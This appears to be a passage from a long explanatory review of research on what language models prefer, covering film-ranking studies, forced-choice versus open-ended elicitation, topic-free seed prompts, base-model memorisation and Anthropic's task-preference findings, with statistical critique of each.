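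Jee and Shaw also expected acclaimed hits to beat acclaimed-only films, since the hits have both kinds of success, but they didn't do so consistently. Among the larger models, the hits won 52.7 per cent of these pairings with GPT-5.4, 48.2 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 41.9 per cent with Qwen2.5-Plus and 41.2 per cent with Mistral Large 3. Jee and Shaw report the GPT-5.4 result as highly significant ($p < 0.001$) and the other three as non-significant, which is odd, because 41.2 is much further from 50 than 52.7 is.

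The likely explanation is a one-sided test, which asks only whether the hits won *more* than half. If $n$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ the win rate, the distance from an even split in standard errors is

$$z = \frac{p - 0.5}{0.5/\sqrt{n}}.$$

To be significant at that level in a one-sided test, 52.7 per cent needs a $z$ of about 3.1, which takes roughly 3,300 comparisons. If Mistral Large 3 made as many, its 41.2 per cent is about ten standard errors below an even split. "Non-significant" can then mean only that the model did not significantly prefer the hits, and a two-sided test would have shown a clear preference for the obscure films in both Mistral Large 3 and Qwen2.5-Plus. The study also states that three of the four smaller models significantly preferred the hits, but its table lists Claude Haiku 4.5 at 50.6 per cent, which is non-significant, and Qwen2.5-Turbo at 46.3 per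 cent, so at most two can have done so.

This calculation treats the comparisons as independent, but they aren't, because the same 200 films appear repeatedly. In its guidance on the statistics of model evaluations, Anthropic reports that accounting for related questions can more than triple standard errors. If that were true here, GPT-5.4's preference for the hits would be little more than one standard error from an even split and could easily be chance. Mistral's preference for the obscure films would still be distinguishable from chance, as would every model's much larger preference for acclaimed-only over successful-only films.

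### Why the sign changes

The sets differ in more than acclaim. Acclaimed hits are much better known than acclaimed-only films, and successful-only films tend to have lower ratings from the public. To see how much of the ranking these differences explain, Jee and Shaw ran four regressions on the films' strengths, adding more information each time. The coefficients below compare each set with the acclaimed hits, in standard deviations of strength:

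| | Sets only | Plus era | Plus number of IMDb votes | Plus IMDb rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acclaimed only | −0.219 | −0.138 | +0.638 | +0.554 |
| Successful only | −1.192 | −1.136 | −0.801 | −0.150 |
| Variation explained | 27.0% | 30.0% | 40.5% | 54.0% |

In the first two regressions, acclaimed-only films score slightly below acclaimed hits. Once the number of votes is in the regression, they score well above them. The change follows from simple arithmetic. When a regression leaves out a variable, the coefficients of the remaining ones absorb its effect:

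$$\underbrace{-0.138}_{\text{without votes}} = \underbrace{0.638}_{\text{with votes}} + \underbrace{0.235}_{\text{effect of votes}} \times\; \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the average difference in the logarithm of votes between the two sets, for films of the same era. Solving for it gives $\delta = -3.3$. If Jee and Shaw used natural logarithms, acclaimed-only films have about 27 times fewer votes than comparable acclaimed hits. Models like visible films somewhat more than invisible ones, and over a gap that wide the effect is large enough to hide a preference in the other direction.

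The positive coefficient estimates how a model would rank *Pather Panchali* if it were as widely seen as *The Godfather* and still not a commercial success. Jee and Shaw checked that the predictors did not overlap enough to make the estimates unreliable, but few acclaimed-only films can be anywhere near as visible as the typical acclaimed hit. The estimate therefore relies on the assumption that visibility has the same effect at both ends of the scale. Vote counts are also only a rough measure of how often a film appears in training text. When Jee and Shaw added the number of revisions to each film's Wikipedia article, the coefficient fell only from 0.638 to 0.544, but the two measures are so closely correlated (0.93) that the second adds little information.

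Jee and Shaw consider three explanations for the reversal. Commercial success may add nothing once critics have recognised a film. Or models may know too little about obscure films to rank them as highly as the praise in their training text would justify. A more speculative explanation is that models discount commercial success itself, as some critics do when they value a masterpiece more because few people have seen it. Jee and Shaw connect this last explanation to the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who thought people express their tastes largely by rejecting other people's.

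The table's last column, which adds IMDb ratings, weakens the case that critics influence the comparison between acclaimed-only and successful-only films. These ratings come from the public and predict a film's strength better than anything else in the regression. With visibility controlled, acclaimed-only films are 1.44 standard deviations above successful-only ones (0.638 + 0.801). Adding the ratings reduces the gap to 0.70. About half of the critics' apparent influence could therefore reflect ordinary viewers' opinions, though the remaining gap is sizeable.

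The regressions have 1,600 rows, one for each film and model, but a film has the same number of votes and the same rating in all eight of its rows. Didenko and colleagues describe the standard correction for repeated measurements of one item,

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1),$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the number of measurements per item and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. If the eight models agreed perfectly, the design effect would be 8, and the true standard errors would be $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, times those of 1,600 independent rows. The coefficient of 0.554 for acclaimed-only films would then still be nearly three standard errors from zero. The remaining penalty of 0.150 for successful-only films would be less than one, so it may not exist.

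### Attraction or aversion

A model could prefer *Yojimbo* to *Cars 2* because its training data contains a lot of praise for *Yojimbo* or a lot of jokes about *Cars 2*. Jee and Shaw acknowledge that their design can't tell which. This is because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between the films' strengths. Adding 5 to every film's strength would leave every probability unchanged, so the method has no zero point separating liking from dislike.

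The study has films with both acclaim and success and films with only one of the two, but none with neither. A fourth set of obscure, unacclaimed films would have let Jee and Shaw measure how success affects a model's preference for films that critics ignore. If *Cars 2* lost to a forgotten thriller that nobody praised or mocked, that would be good evidence of aversion to it. If it won, attraction to acclaim would be a more likely explanation for its losses to *Yojimbo*.

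### Larger models, stronger taste

In all four families, the larger model favoured acclaimed-only films over successful-only ones more strongly than the smaller model did. Jee and Shaw had predicted this direction, but four families is a small sample, and all four differences would match the prediction by chance one time in sixteen. Each difference is also large.

Better knowledge of obscure films could explain it. A larger model retains more of its training text, including the reviews of *Pather Panchali*, whereas even a small model has learned about *The Godfather*. If so, size should make little difference when acclaimed hits are paired with successful-only films. From the smaller model to the larger one, the hits' win rate rose by only 0.7 points for OpenAI and fell by 0.7 for Mistral, which fits this explanation. But it rose by 8.5 points in Alibaba's family and by 11.5 in Anthropic's,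 although the small models in those families must have learned about the hits too. Jee and Shaw can't say what else changes with size in those two families.

One candidate is position bias. Random order prevents this bias from favouring any film, but it pulls every win rate towards 50 per cent. Suppose that a model had exactly the same taste as Claude Sonnet 4.6 but went by position in 44 per cent of comparisons. Acclaimed-only films would then beat successful-only ones

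$$0.44 \times 50\% + 0.56 \times 77.7\% \approx 65.5\%$$

of the time, almost exactly the result for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku did show a strong position bias in Blumer and colleagues' test of first names. Such a bias would also explain why Haiku never changed an answer and yet had the least stable ranking, as long as each run drew the order afresh. The small Claude may therefore have the large one's taste and express it less reliably. The same explanation doesn't work for OpenAI, because position bias in the smaller model would have weakened the hits' advantage as well. Comparing each film's win rate when its title came first with its win rate when it came second would settle the matter, and the 160,000 answers should already contain what is needed.

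### Whose taste this is

Jee and Shaw cite survey research showing that professionals and university graduates are overrepresented in the audience for arthouse cinema. People in these groups also write most of the reviews and syllabuses that praise these films. A model that prefers *Portrait of a Lady on Fire* to *The Angry Birds Movie* thus has the taste of roughly the class Assadi assigned Claude to.

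All eight models have this taste, though, and of the four larger ones Claude Sonnet 4.6 has it least. Anthropic's character training can't explain why Mistral's and Alibaba's models prefer *Yojimbo*. The shared source could be the training text, or the people whose judgements of good answers guide post-training at every company. Jee and Shaw didn't test base models, which might have distinguished these two explanations. They also asked only in English, about a canon that leans towards Western Europe and North America, and they don't claim the result extends to books or music.

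### "Prefer", "like" and "recommend"

If the preference belongs to a stable character, it should change little when the question is reworded. Jee and Shaw reworded the question for the four larger models, so that the versions covered "prefer", "like" and "taste". The rankings from these wordings had average correlations between 0.843 and 0.884. Two runs with the same wording correlated at 0.83 to 0.93, so changing the wording seems to have altered the ranking little more than drawing new pairs did.

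Asking the models to recommend a film to a general audience produced rankings that correlated with the others at only about 0.26 to 0.31. The models may still have settled tastes, since this prompt asked what other people would enjoy. Somebody who loves *Pather Panchali* may well suggest another film for a family evening. In the terms of this field, "a general audience" is a cue, and the models responded to it sensibly.

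Models' recommendations may follow popularity more closely than their stated preferences do. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) split items into those that appeared more or less often than average in the data, compared the models' errors in the two groups, and concluded that models still have a popularity bias when they act as recommenders. A model asked which film it prefers may therefore choose one that critics favour, yet recommend a more popular film to someone who asks what to watch.

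Ordinary requests are often ambiguous between the two. "What's worth seeing this weekend?" could ask for the model's judgement or for something the user will enjoy, and the model has to infer which from the context, perhaps including information about the user. Jee and Shaw suggest that the preference for acclaimed films could reach users through such requests, even though it largely disappears when the model is knowingly choosing for a general audience. They didn't test any ambiguous wordings.

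### Forced choice or open question

Jee and Shaw forced the models to choose because open questions about taste often produce hedged answers. Other researchers think that forcing a choice creates much of the preference it appears to measure. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, argue that we can't draw conclusions about a model from the side it takes if it takes sides only when forced.

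The researchers used the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned", with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. When the prompt did not insist on a choice, even the most compliant of ten models failed to give a usable answer to about a quarter of the propositions, and four models gave no usable answers at all. In a sample of the unusable answers, 95 per cent stressed that the model could not express an opinion. The researchers then added pressure to the prompts, and the most extreme version claimed that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model did not choose. Under pressure, the GPT-3.5 models mostly chose one of the four answers, but the GPT-4 models hardly ever did.

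The forced answers also depended on small differences in wording. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten paraphrases of the question, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers like these on 23 of the 62 propositions, and a model from Mistral did so on 14. The paraphrases moved each model on the compass by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

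Röttger and colleagues then had the same two models write freely, for example in a blog post about the proposition. On about one proposition in three, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in free text. None changed in the opposite direction. Such a one-sided shift looks more like an effect of format, such as a tendency to tick "agree", than a change of position on dozens of separate issues. The free texts were also inconsistent with each other, as GPT-3.5 contradicted itself between writing tasks on 13 propositions and the Mistral model on 10. The prompt still told the models to take a clear stance, so the experiment compares two kinds of forced answer and doesn't show what a model volunteers.

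These findings apply only in part to the film study. Its models are two years newer, and developers deliberately train models to stay neutral on politics but probably not on films. The film rankings also changed much less than the political answers did when the questions were reworded, but Jee and Shaw varied only the wording, not the format. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) varied the format by having five models judge job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist. On three of six cultural dimensions, the models showed different preferences when they rated two letters against each other than when they rated each on its own. Having the models explain themselves before answering had a larger effect. On long-term versus short-term orientation, it shifted the average rating by 0.77, compared with 0.05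 for switching between comparative and separate rating. A film study in which the models had to give reasons first might produce a noticeably different ranking.

Mazeika and others earlier found that GPT-4o's forced choices ranked lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o about every pair of 11 countries. Its answers again ranked the countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but on a five-point scale it chose "No preference" in 100 per cent of comparisons.

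Khan and colleagues conclude that the question created the ranking and that the model, given the chance, values all lives equally. But a developer would certainly want a model to say that all lives are equal, so "No preference" may be a trained reply that hides a real pattern in its choices. Mahajan and colleagues, however, saw an improvement after leaving out neutral answers, which suggests that these answers at least partly mark comparisons where the model has little preference. A neutral option would be worth adding to the film comparisons, especially those between acclaimed hits and acclaimed-only films, where the models came closest to an even split.

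Researchers disagree about which way forcing distorts the results. Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou found in *Break the Checkbox* that models' answers resembled those of particular cultures more when the models didn't have to choose from a list. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Dominguez-Olmedo and others in which survey answers moved towards chance once the researchers had corrected for order and labels, and a study by Moore and others in which multiple-choice and open answers were fairly consistent. They also cite a direct comparison of a values questionnaire with free-text responses to situations. Across 14 models, the median correlation between a model's two rankings was 0.04, so one ranking was almost no help in predicting the other.

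In Didenko and colleagues' tests of 20 models, changing the role, topic, language or temperature could move a model's score by more than a fifth of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed much the same. If this holds for films, the finding that GPT-5.4 favours acclaimed films more than Claude Sonnet 4.6 does is more trustworthy than either model's percentage. Röttger and colleagues advise researchers to limit their claims to the setting they tested.

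Forced choice can compare films that a model would never name on its own, and it can do so in the same way for every model, which is why it could detect a taste for obscure films. Unless it includes an option to decline, it can't show whether the model is indifferent between two films. An open question shows which films a model names on its own and when it refuses to answer, and it is closer to how people use chatbots. But the model can name only films it recalls, so its answers reflect fame as well as preference. Suppose that a model prefers *Pather Panchali* to *The Godfather* in 60 per cent of direct comparisons, but recalls *The Godfather* 20 times as often. If the chance of naming a film is proportional to both preference and recall, the model will name *The Godfather* about 13 times as often as *Pather Panchali*.

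The five films that Claude named for Assadi fit this pattern. *Spirited Away* and *The Godfather* are also near the top of the forced-choice ranking. The other three, *The Shawshank Redemption*, *Inception* and *Casablanca*, are at least as famous, and none of the five is as obscure as *Pather Panchali*.

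## Prompts with no topic: what models write when nothing is asked

Even an open question about films sets the topic. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) used prompts without one. They gave 16 models a few words, such as "Actually," or just a punctuation mark, let them continue, and sorted the resulting 256,000 texts by subject. More than half of the texts from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models were about programming or mathematics. For Meta's Llama models, the most common subject was literature.

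### The seeds

Kwon and Zou call these short openings seed prompts. A seed had to be brief, with no names and no words that belong to a particular subject. It also had to be open-ended, so that no single continuation was the right one. They wrote six seeds in each of six styles:

| Style | Examples |
|---|---|
| Conversational softeners | "Actually,"; "You know," |
| Chain of thought | "Let's think step by step."; "Let's break this down." |
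| Declarative | "I want to talk about something." |
| Rhetorical questions | "Shall we explore something?" |
| Expository | "This paper discusses"; "The findings demonstrate" |
| Punctuation only | "?"; "!" |

The models included two GPT-OSS models, two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, five Llama models and seven of Alibaba's Qwen models. All were post-trained and date from 2025 or earlier. Each produced 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens, starting from a randomly chosen seed. The temperature was 1, but at each step the software drew only from the most likely tokens that together had 90 per cent of the probability. Unusual subjects therefore probably came up a little less often than they would have without this cutoff.

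The models received only the seed, with no system prompt or chat template. The experiment therefore needed models that the researchers could run without a company's hidden instructions. Outsiders can't normally run Claude this way, and the nearest equivalent is to let two Claude instances talk to each other without a task.

### From a text to a topic

Without a template, models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase. Kwon and Zou counted a passage as degenerate if a phrase of at least 10 characters occurred at least five times in a row and the repeated part made up at least 5 per cent of the text. More than 96 per cent of these loops continued to the token limit, so the researchers kept only the text before each loop.

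GPT-OSS-120B, the larger of the two GPT-OSS models, then gave each text a category, such as mathematics, and a subcategory, such as topology, without any restriction on the labels. After excluding the 3.8 per cent of texts that it failed to label, the researchers found 123 categories with at least 50 texts each, including law, archaeology and fashion.

Another model turned each text into an embedding, the kind of numerical summary Jiang and colleagues used to compare answers. A program called UMAP then placed texts with similar embeddings close together on a map. The map doesn't depend on the labels, so it offers a partial check on them. For example, Qwen's exam questions form a separate cluster. A second embedding model gave a very similar map, although the researchers also changed one of UMAP's settings to make the two maps easier to compare. A flat map can't preserve all the distances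 between embeddings, so the distance between two clusters means little.

### What each family wrote

| | GPT-OSS | DeepSeek | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming and mathematics | 51.7% | 19.9% | Lowest of the four | 22.7% |
| Religion | Under 0.05% | 4.6% | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| Programming texts rated advanced or expert | 68.2% | 56.4% | 27.6% | 35.7% |
| Average length of a repeated phrase (characters) | 42 | 143 | 218 | 250 |

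Of GPT-OSS's texts, 27.1 per cent were about programming and 24.6 per cent about mathematics. Llama wrote about literature in 9.1 per cent of its texts, psychology in 7.6 per cent and philosophy in 6.7 per cent. Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions. But programming and mathematics were among the five most common categories in every model family, and even DeepSeek wrote about them more than four times as often as about religion.

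The families also differed within a subject. In programming, GPT-OSS mostly wrote about designing algorithms, Llama and Qwen about Python, and DeepSeek about Fortran, a much older language. In mathematics, GPT-OSS favoured number theory and the others favoured algebra, often just basic arithmetic or polynomials. Llama's fiction leaned towards fantasy.

Claude Opus 4.5 rated the difficulty of the programming and mathematics texts on a four-point scale and was told to put any competition-style problem in the top level, "expert". GPT-OSS often writes about such problems, so its high difficulty score partly reflects its choice of topics. The differences between model families were smaller when Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the texts, but GPT-OSS still had more texts in the upper levels.

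About 6.8 per cent of all texts contained a loop. The share ranged from 1.9 per cent for DeepSeek to 10.3 per cent for Qwen. GPT-OSS tended to repeat formatting, such as the markers around code blocks, so its repeated phrases are short. DeepSeek's loops began after about 3,000 characters on average, and those of GPT-OSS and Qwen after more than 6,000. One Llama text repeated links to somebody's Facebook and Instagram accounts, and the links still worked in January 2026.

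A simple classifier, given only the embedding of a single text, identified the model family that wrote it 80.4 per cent of the time. Always guessing Qwen, which supplied seven of the 16 models, would be right about 44 per cent of the time. The classifier identified the exact model 49.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent by chance, and most of its errors were between models that differed only in size. Embeddings reflect format as well as subject, so some of its accuracy may come from formatting such as Qwen's lists of answers.

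DeepSeek's religious texts are weaker evidence of a family trait than the table suggests. The 4.6 per cent figure is reliable for its two models together, since it is based on some 32,000 texts. But Kwon and Zou found that models within a family wrote about similar subjects except in DeepSeek's case, so most of the religious texts could come from just one of its two models.

### GPT-OSS as its own judge

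GPT-OSS-120B labelled its own texts as well as those of the other models. It might, for example, recognise mathematics more readily in its own style of writing. To check for this, Kwon and Zou had Claude Opus 4.5 and a Gemini 2.5 model relabel 32,768 of the texts. After the researchers merged labels such as "sport" and "sports", any two of the three labellers agreed on the category 72 to 75 per cent of the time, and all three agreed 63 per cent of the time.

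Agreement was only moderate, but the most common disagreements were between neighbouring subjects, such as medicine and biology or computer science and mathematics. Disagreements between the last two can move texts between the 27.1 and 24.6 per cent shares without changing their total much. With all three labellers, programming and mathematics together make up more than half of GPT-OSS's output, and their combined share is lowest for Llama. The main result therefore doesn't depend on GPT-OSS labelling its own output.

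There is no good human standard to compare the labels with. The researchers labelled about 100 texts by hand and found the method slow and unreliable. They also looked through about 200 of GPT-OSS's labels, which seemed sensible, but didn't count the errors. These checks would have missed any tendency that all three labellers share, such as calling any text with code in it "programming".

### How neutral the seeds are

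A prompt that names no topic can still suggest one. The expository seed "The findings demonstrate" sounds like the summary of a scientific paper, and expository seeds produced more medicine and biology than the others. Softeners, chain-of-thought seeds and punctuation led more often to mathematics and programming. "Let's think step by step" is a natural way to begin a worked solution, so it suggests mathematics more than fiction.

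GPT-OSS's 27.1 per cent for programming is therefore an average that depends on the mixture of seeds used. The differences between families are more reliable, because every family received the same seeds in roughly the same proportions.

Kwon and Zou tested how much the choice of seeds mattered by dividing the 36 into two halves, each with three seeds from every style, and comparing the topics. Their measure was the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. If category $i$ has share $p_i$ in one set of texts and $q_i$ in the other, and $m_i$ is the average of the two shares, the divergence is

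$$\text{JS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}.$$

The measure is 0 when the two sets have the same distribution of topics and 1 when they have no topic in common. Over ten random divisions, the average was 0.053 for Llama, 0.056 for Qwen, 0.071 for DeepSeek and 0.075 for GPT-OSS.

The researchers call these distributions highly similar. But if a model wrote about only two subjects and the share of one rose from 50 to 75 per cent, which most people would consider a real change, the divergence would be about 0.049. The two GPT-OSS models, which differ sixfold in size, have a divergence of only 0.06 from each other. So replacing half the seeds with others of the same style changed GPT-OSS's topics slightly more than replacing the large model with the small one. Much of the difference may come from rare categories, since the most common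 ones kept similar shares in both halves. Both halves contained every style equally, so this test couldn't detect any effect of style.

### What goes with the template

When Kwon and Zou gave models the same seeds inside a chat template, the models often replied with short questions about what the user wanted. For example, a model might respond to "Let's think step by step." with "What would you like to think through step by step?" Kwon and Zou don't report how often this happened, but one would expect an assistant to ask this when the user's message seems incomplete.

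Kwon and Zou also tested the template on the request for a metaphor about time, which had often produced river metaphors in Jiang and colleagues' study. With the template, 14 models mostly compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, they also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow. Kwon and Zou give a scatter plot and examples but no count of the metaphors, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

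Together AI's *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026), a blog post from the company where both researchers work, treats the template as a constraint that hides a model's natural behaviour. But that constraint is much of what someone interested in the assistant's tastes wants to study. The template marks the next text as the Assistant's. Without it, "Actually," could open a novel, a sermon or a forum post, and the model can continue as any of their authors. Llama wrote one story about a woman called Aisling who sees children in her dreams, and DeepSeek wrote a Bible study that quoted Matthew and Hebrews. We can't tell from these texts whether the Assistant in either model family likes fantasy or is religious.

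*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how much the Assistant depends on the template using *entropy*, which is low when a model is nearly certain of the next token and high when many tokens are plausible. The assistant version of Llama 3.1 70B had a median entropy of 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web text without a template. These values correspond to about 1.02 and 5.7 tokens in effective number of options, the measure used earlier for metaphors.

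Those two conditions differ in the text as well as the template, so the researchers also showed the model the same replies in three formats. It was most certain when the template marked a reply as the Assistant's, and less certain when the template marked it as the user's or when there was no template. The corresponding base model showed only a modest difference between formats. In another test, the assistant version was most certain when it both wrote and read a text as the default Assistant, and less certain when a system prompt had told it to be a pirate or a scientist. The template seems to bring out one specific character.

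Some effects of post-training remain when the template is removed, though. The assistant version of Llama was still more certain when reading its own replies than when reading those of other models, whereas the base model wasn't. Asvin G. and Lindsey followed this effect through the training of another model, OLMo 3 32B. After training on example replies, the effect appeared only in the Assistant's turn. After the next stage, training on comparisons between better and worse replies, it also appeared without the template.

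The Assistant persona also appears sometimes in Kwon and Zou's texts. One GPT-OSS loop consisted of "You're welcome!" and offers of further help. Polite phrases such as "let me know", "thank" and "feel free to" appeared in 27.8 per cent of Qwen's texts with loops, 26.9 per cent of GPT-OSS's, 14.6 per cent of Llama's and 0.6 per cent of DeepSeek's. For Qwen, that is about 3 per cent of all its texts. These models had already been trained as assistants, so their texts come from something between a base model and an assistant, although Together AI describes the experiment as a glimpse of what a model has learned "before alignment and prompting take over".

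### Preference or training mix

The experiment measured which subjects GPT-OSS tends to write about after a handful of opening words. GPT-OSS often wrote about programming, but this isn't an elicited preference, because nobody asked it a question. A simpler explanation is that it learned from a lot of text about programming and mathematics.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) supports this, describing pre-training on trillions of tokens "with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge". Kwon and Zou suspect that Qwen's exam questions come from exam material in its training data. They also point out that developers have good reason to include plenty of mathematics and programming, because popular benchmarks test both. This would explain why these subjects ranked high in every model family.

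Post-training could also affect the mix of topics, since both GPT-OSS models are reasoning models. In one published sample, GPT-OSS continues the prompt "In fact," by partly recalling a programming olympiad problem, considering another approach and planning the code. This reads more like a reasoning model's working than a textbook. But the reasoning and ordinary versions of Qwen3-235B wrote about very similar subjects, with a divergence of only 0.07, so training a model to reason doesn't always change its topics much.

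How often a model writes about a topic doesn't measure its ability in that topic either. Kwon and Zou note that GPT-OSS wrote about law in less than 0.2 per cent of its texts, the lowest share of any family, but isn't necessarily worse than the others on legal benchmarks. They give no scores to support this, and the benchmark paper they cite is from 2023, before GPT-OSS existed. Mathematics and programming are a better example. According to Together AI, all the tested models are broadly competitive in both, so the researchers had expected the families to write about similar subjects. Llama rarely writes about either subject unprompted, though it can evidently solve many problems in both.

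Frequency doesn't have to match preference either. In Jee and Shaw's film study, models usually chose acclaimed films over much more widely seen ones. A similar experiment could ask GPT-OSS and Llama, using their chat templates, to choose between writing a program and writing a story. If GPT-OSS chose the program much more often than Llama did, the topics it writes about unprompted would be evidence about the Assistant's preferences. If the two models chose alike, those topics would be better explained as a by-product of training.

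### Base models without a prompt

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the same seeds on base models, which have no trained Assistant that could have preferences. The closest later work, *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026), studied how often base models copy their training text. It used three models whose training text is public, so all of it could be searched for matches. The models received only the marker that begins a document in one condition, and the marker plus one common word, such as "The", in another. Each model wrote 10,000 texts of up to 256 tokens per condition, at a temperature of 0.7.

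When OLMo 3 32B's base model was given only the marker, 41.4 per cent of its texts contained a passage of at least 50 tokens that appears word for word in its training text. When the prompt was an everyday sentence, the share was below 1 per cent for all three models. The researchers examined 100 of OLMo's matching texts, choosing complete and long matches first, and 72 were code or coding exercises. For a smaller model called Comma, about half were software licences and code. These samples show that a model can produce a lot of code from an empty prompt without having been trained as an assistant. They don't show what the models write about overall, because long matches favour material that many websites copy.

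Comma also provides something close to a controlled test of the training-mix explanation. DFM Decoder is Comma after further training on 30 billion tokens, two-thirds of them from a Danish collection. This added only 1.5 per cent to Comma's original 2 trillion training tokens, yet with no prompt, DFM Decoder wrote mostly in Danish. Its long matches included formulaic notices from 18th- and 19th-century newspapers. When prompted with a single common English word, it again copied English training text, at about the same rate as when prompted with the opening of an English training document.

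One English word is enough to change the language DFM Decoder writes in, so its Danish output doesn't show that it prefers Danish. The result also suggests that recent training influences unprompted text far more than its share of total training would predict. GPT-OSS's most recent training was post-training, so the many algorithms it writes may reflect post-training exercises as much as the books and code in its earlier training data.

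Base models also give more varied answers when a prompt does ask for something. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave base and assistant models eight prompts such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and collected 50 answers to each at temperature 1. In all eight areas, which included sports, philosophers and inventions, the assistant models gave fewer distinct answers and repeated their most common one more often. Post-training thus narrows the answers to prompts like these, but we can't tell from this whether it also made Llama write more fiction. We could test that by running the 36 seeds on both the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 70B. If the base model wrote about literature just as often, Llama's stories would come from its pre-training and not from the character that Meta trained.

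## Philosophers, tasks and free conversation: Anthropic's reports on Claude

Anthropic publishes a system card for each new Claude model, a report on how the company tested it. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, was the first to include a chapter of impressions from staff who had talked to the model. Most people couldn't try the model themselves, because Anthropic gave it only to partner organisations for cybersecurity work.

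### Fisher and Nagel

Staff noticed that Mythos Preview brought up Mark Fisher, the British cultural theorist who wrote *Capitalist Realism*, in several unrelated conversations about philosophy. When asked about him, it gave replies such as "I was hoping you'd ask about Fisher." The American philosopher Thomas Nagel also came up repeatedly. Mythos Preview cited his 1974 essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" while explaining a choice in a test of its preferences. Using tools that put the model's internal activity into words, researchers also found references to Nagel in that activity when the conversation was about consciousness and experience.

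Anthropic doesn't say how often either name came up or how many conversations about philosophy the staff had, and it gives no figures for any other model. If every recent Claude model mentioned Fisher in 1 per cent of such conversations, five hundred conversations would produce about five mentions, and staff could truthfully report that he had come up several times.

Anthropic asks readers to treat the whole chapter as illustrative, and warns that a particular context and conversation partner shaped even its confident claims. Staff found that Mythos Preview often adopted the user's way of writing, so an employee who writes like a reader of Fisher might have prompted the mentions. The day after publication, Anthropic removed a quotation from the same collection of anecdotes because it had come from Claude Opus 4.6. Its inclusion may have been a clerical error, but the quotation evidently hadn't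 looked out of place.

Mythos Preview's mentions of Nagel are weaker evidence of taste than its mentions of Fisher. People who write about consciousness often cite Nagel, and Mythos Preview mentioned his essay when asked to design an artwork about the sensory world of a non-human animal, which is close to the essay's title. Nagel would also suit the persona that Claude's favourite books suggested, an AI curious about minds. Fisher is harder to predict from the topic. In *Claude Mythos is particularly fond of Mark Fisher and Thomas Nagel*, Carrigan asked whether anyone had a plausible explanation. A first step would be to check whether there is anything to explain, by giving Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 the same few hundred opening questions about philosophy and counting the philosophers each one names.

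### Choosing between tasks

Anthropic's test of task preferences is much more systematic. A language model wrote 3,600 tasks, which Anthropic filtered for realism. Of these, 3,170 resembled what people ask Claude to do, such as coding, writing and analysis. The other 430 were unusual requests, including harmful ones and some that let Claude choose its own topic. Anthropic gave Claude two tasks at a time, said the choice was entirely up to it, and asked it to complete the one it preferred.

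The tasks competed in 50 rounds of a Swiss tournament, in which nobody drops out and each round pairs competitors with similar results so far. If every task took part in every round, each model made 90,000 choices. Anthropic turned these into Elo ratings, a system from chess. If tasks $A$ and $B$ have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected share of wins for $A$ is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

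After the comparison, $A$'s rating changes by $K(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets the size of the step. A task rated 1,600 should beat one rated 1,400 about 76 per cent of the time. With $K = 32$, the higher-rated task gains 8 points for a win and drops 24 for a loss. The curve has the same shape as in the Bradley–Terry model, but Elo updates the ratings after each comparison instead of fitting them all at once.

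Another language model scored every task on seven qualities, including urgency and agency. Helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty predicted the ratings best. Mythos Preview's ratings had the highest correlation with difficulty of any model tested, and *Task Preferences*, an unofficial summary, puts that correlation at roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Mythos Preview was also the only model with a significant positive correlation between preference and agency.

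The difficulty scale ran from 0 (looking something up) to 10 (research). Difficulty correlated strongly with complexity (0.83) and novelty (0.76), so Anthropic interprets the result as a preference for substantial tasks over trivial ones. A follow-up experiment supports this. Mythos Preview liked inventing music, mathematics or ecosystems as much as inventing languages, a favourite task that on its own might have suggested a fondness for linguistics. When Anthropic reduced the language task to writing a simple vocabulary list, it lost much of its appeal.

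Anthropic also reworded the question. It tried a casual version, a version in which other AI agents would do the leftover tasks, and versions that asked which task seemed most enjoyable, engaging or helpful. Apart from "helpful", the rankings from different wordings correlated at 0.73 to 0.89. The ranking for "helpful" correlated at only 0.48 with the ranking for what the model preferred. Similarly, Jee and Shaw found that models ranked films very differently when asked what they preferred and what they would recommend.

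Harmful tasks complicate these figures, because Claude puts them last under almost any wording, and that alone makes two rankings look alike. Suppose that a share $p$ of the tasks is harmful and that both rankings place them $d$ standard deviations below the others, while the rankings of the harmless tasks have nothing in common. The overall correlation is then

$$\frac{p(1-p)d^2}{1 + p(1-p)d^2}.$$

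If 300 of the 3,600 tasks are harmful and the gap between harmful and harmless tasks is 3 standard deviations, that gap alone produces a correlation of 0.41. On the same assumptions, overall correlations of 0.73 to 0.89 would mean correlations of 0.54 to 0.81 among the harmless tasks, and an overall correlation of 0.48 would mean only about 0.12. Preferences between ordinary tasks may therefore be less stable than the published figures suggest, and what Mythos Preview prefers may differ more from what it considers helpful.

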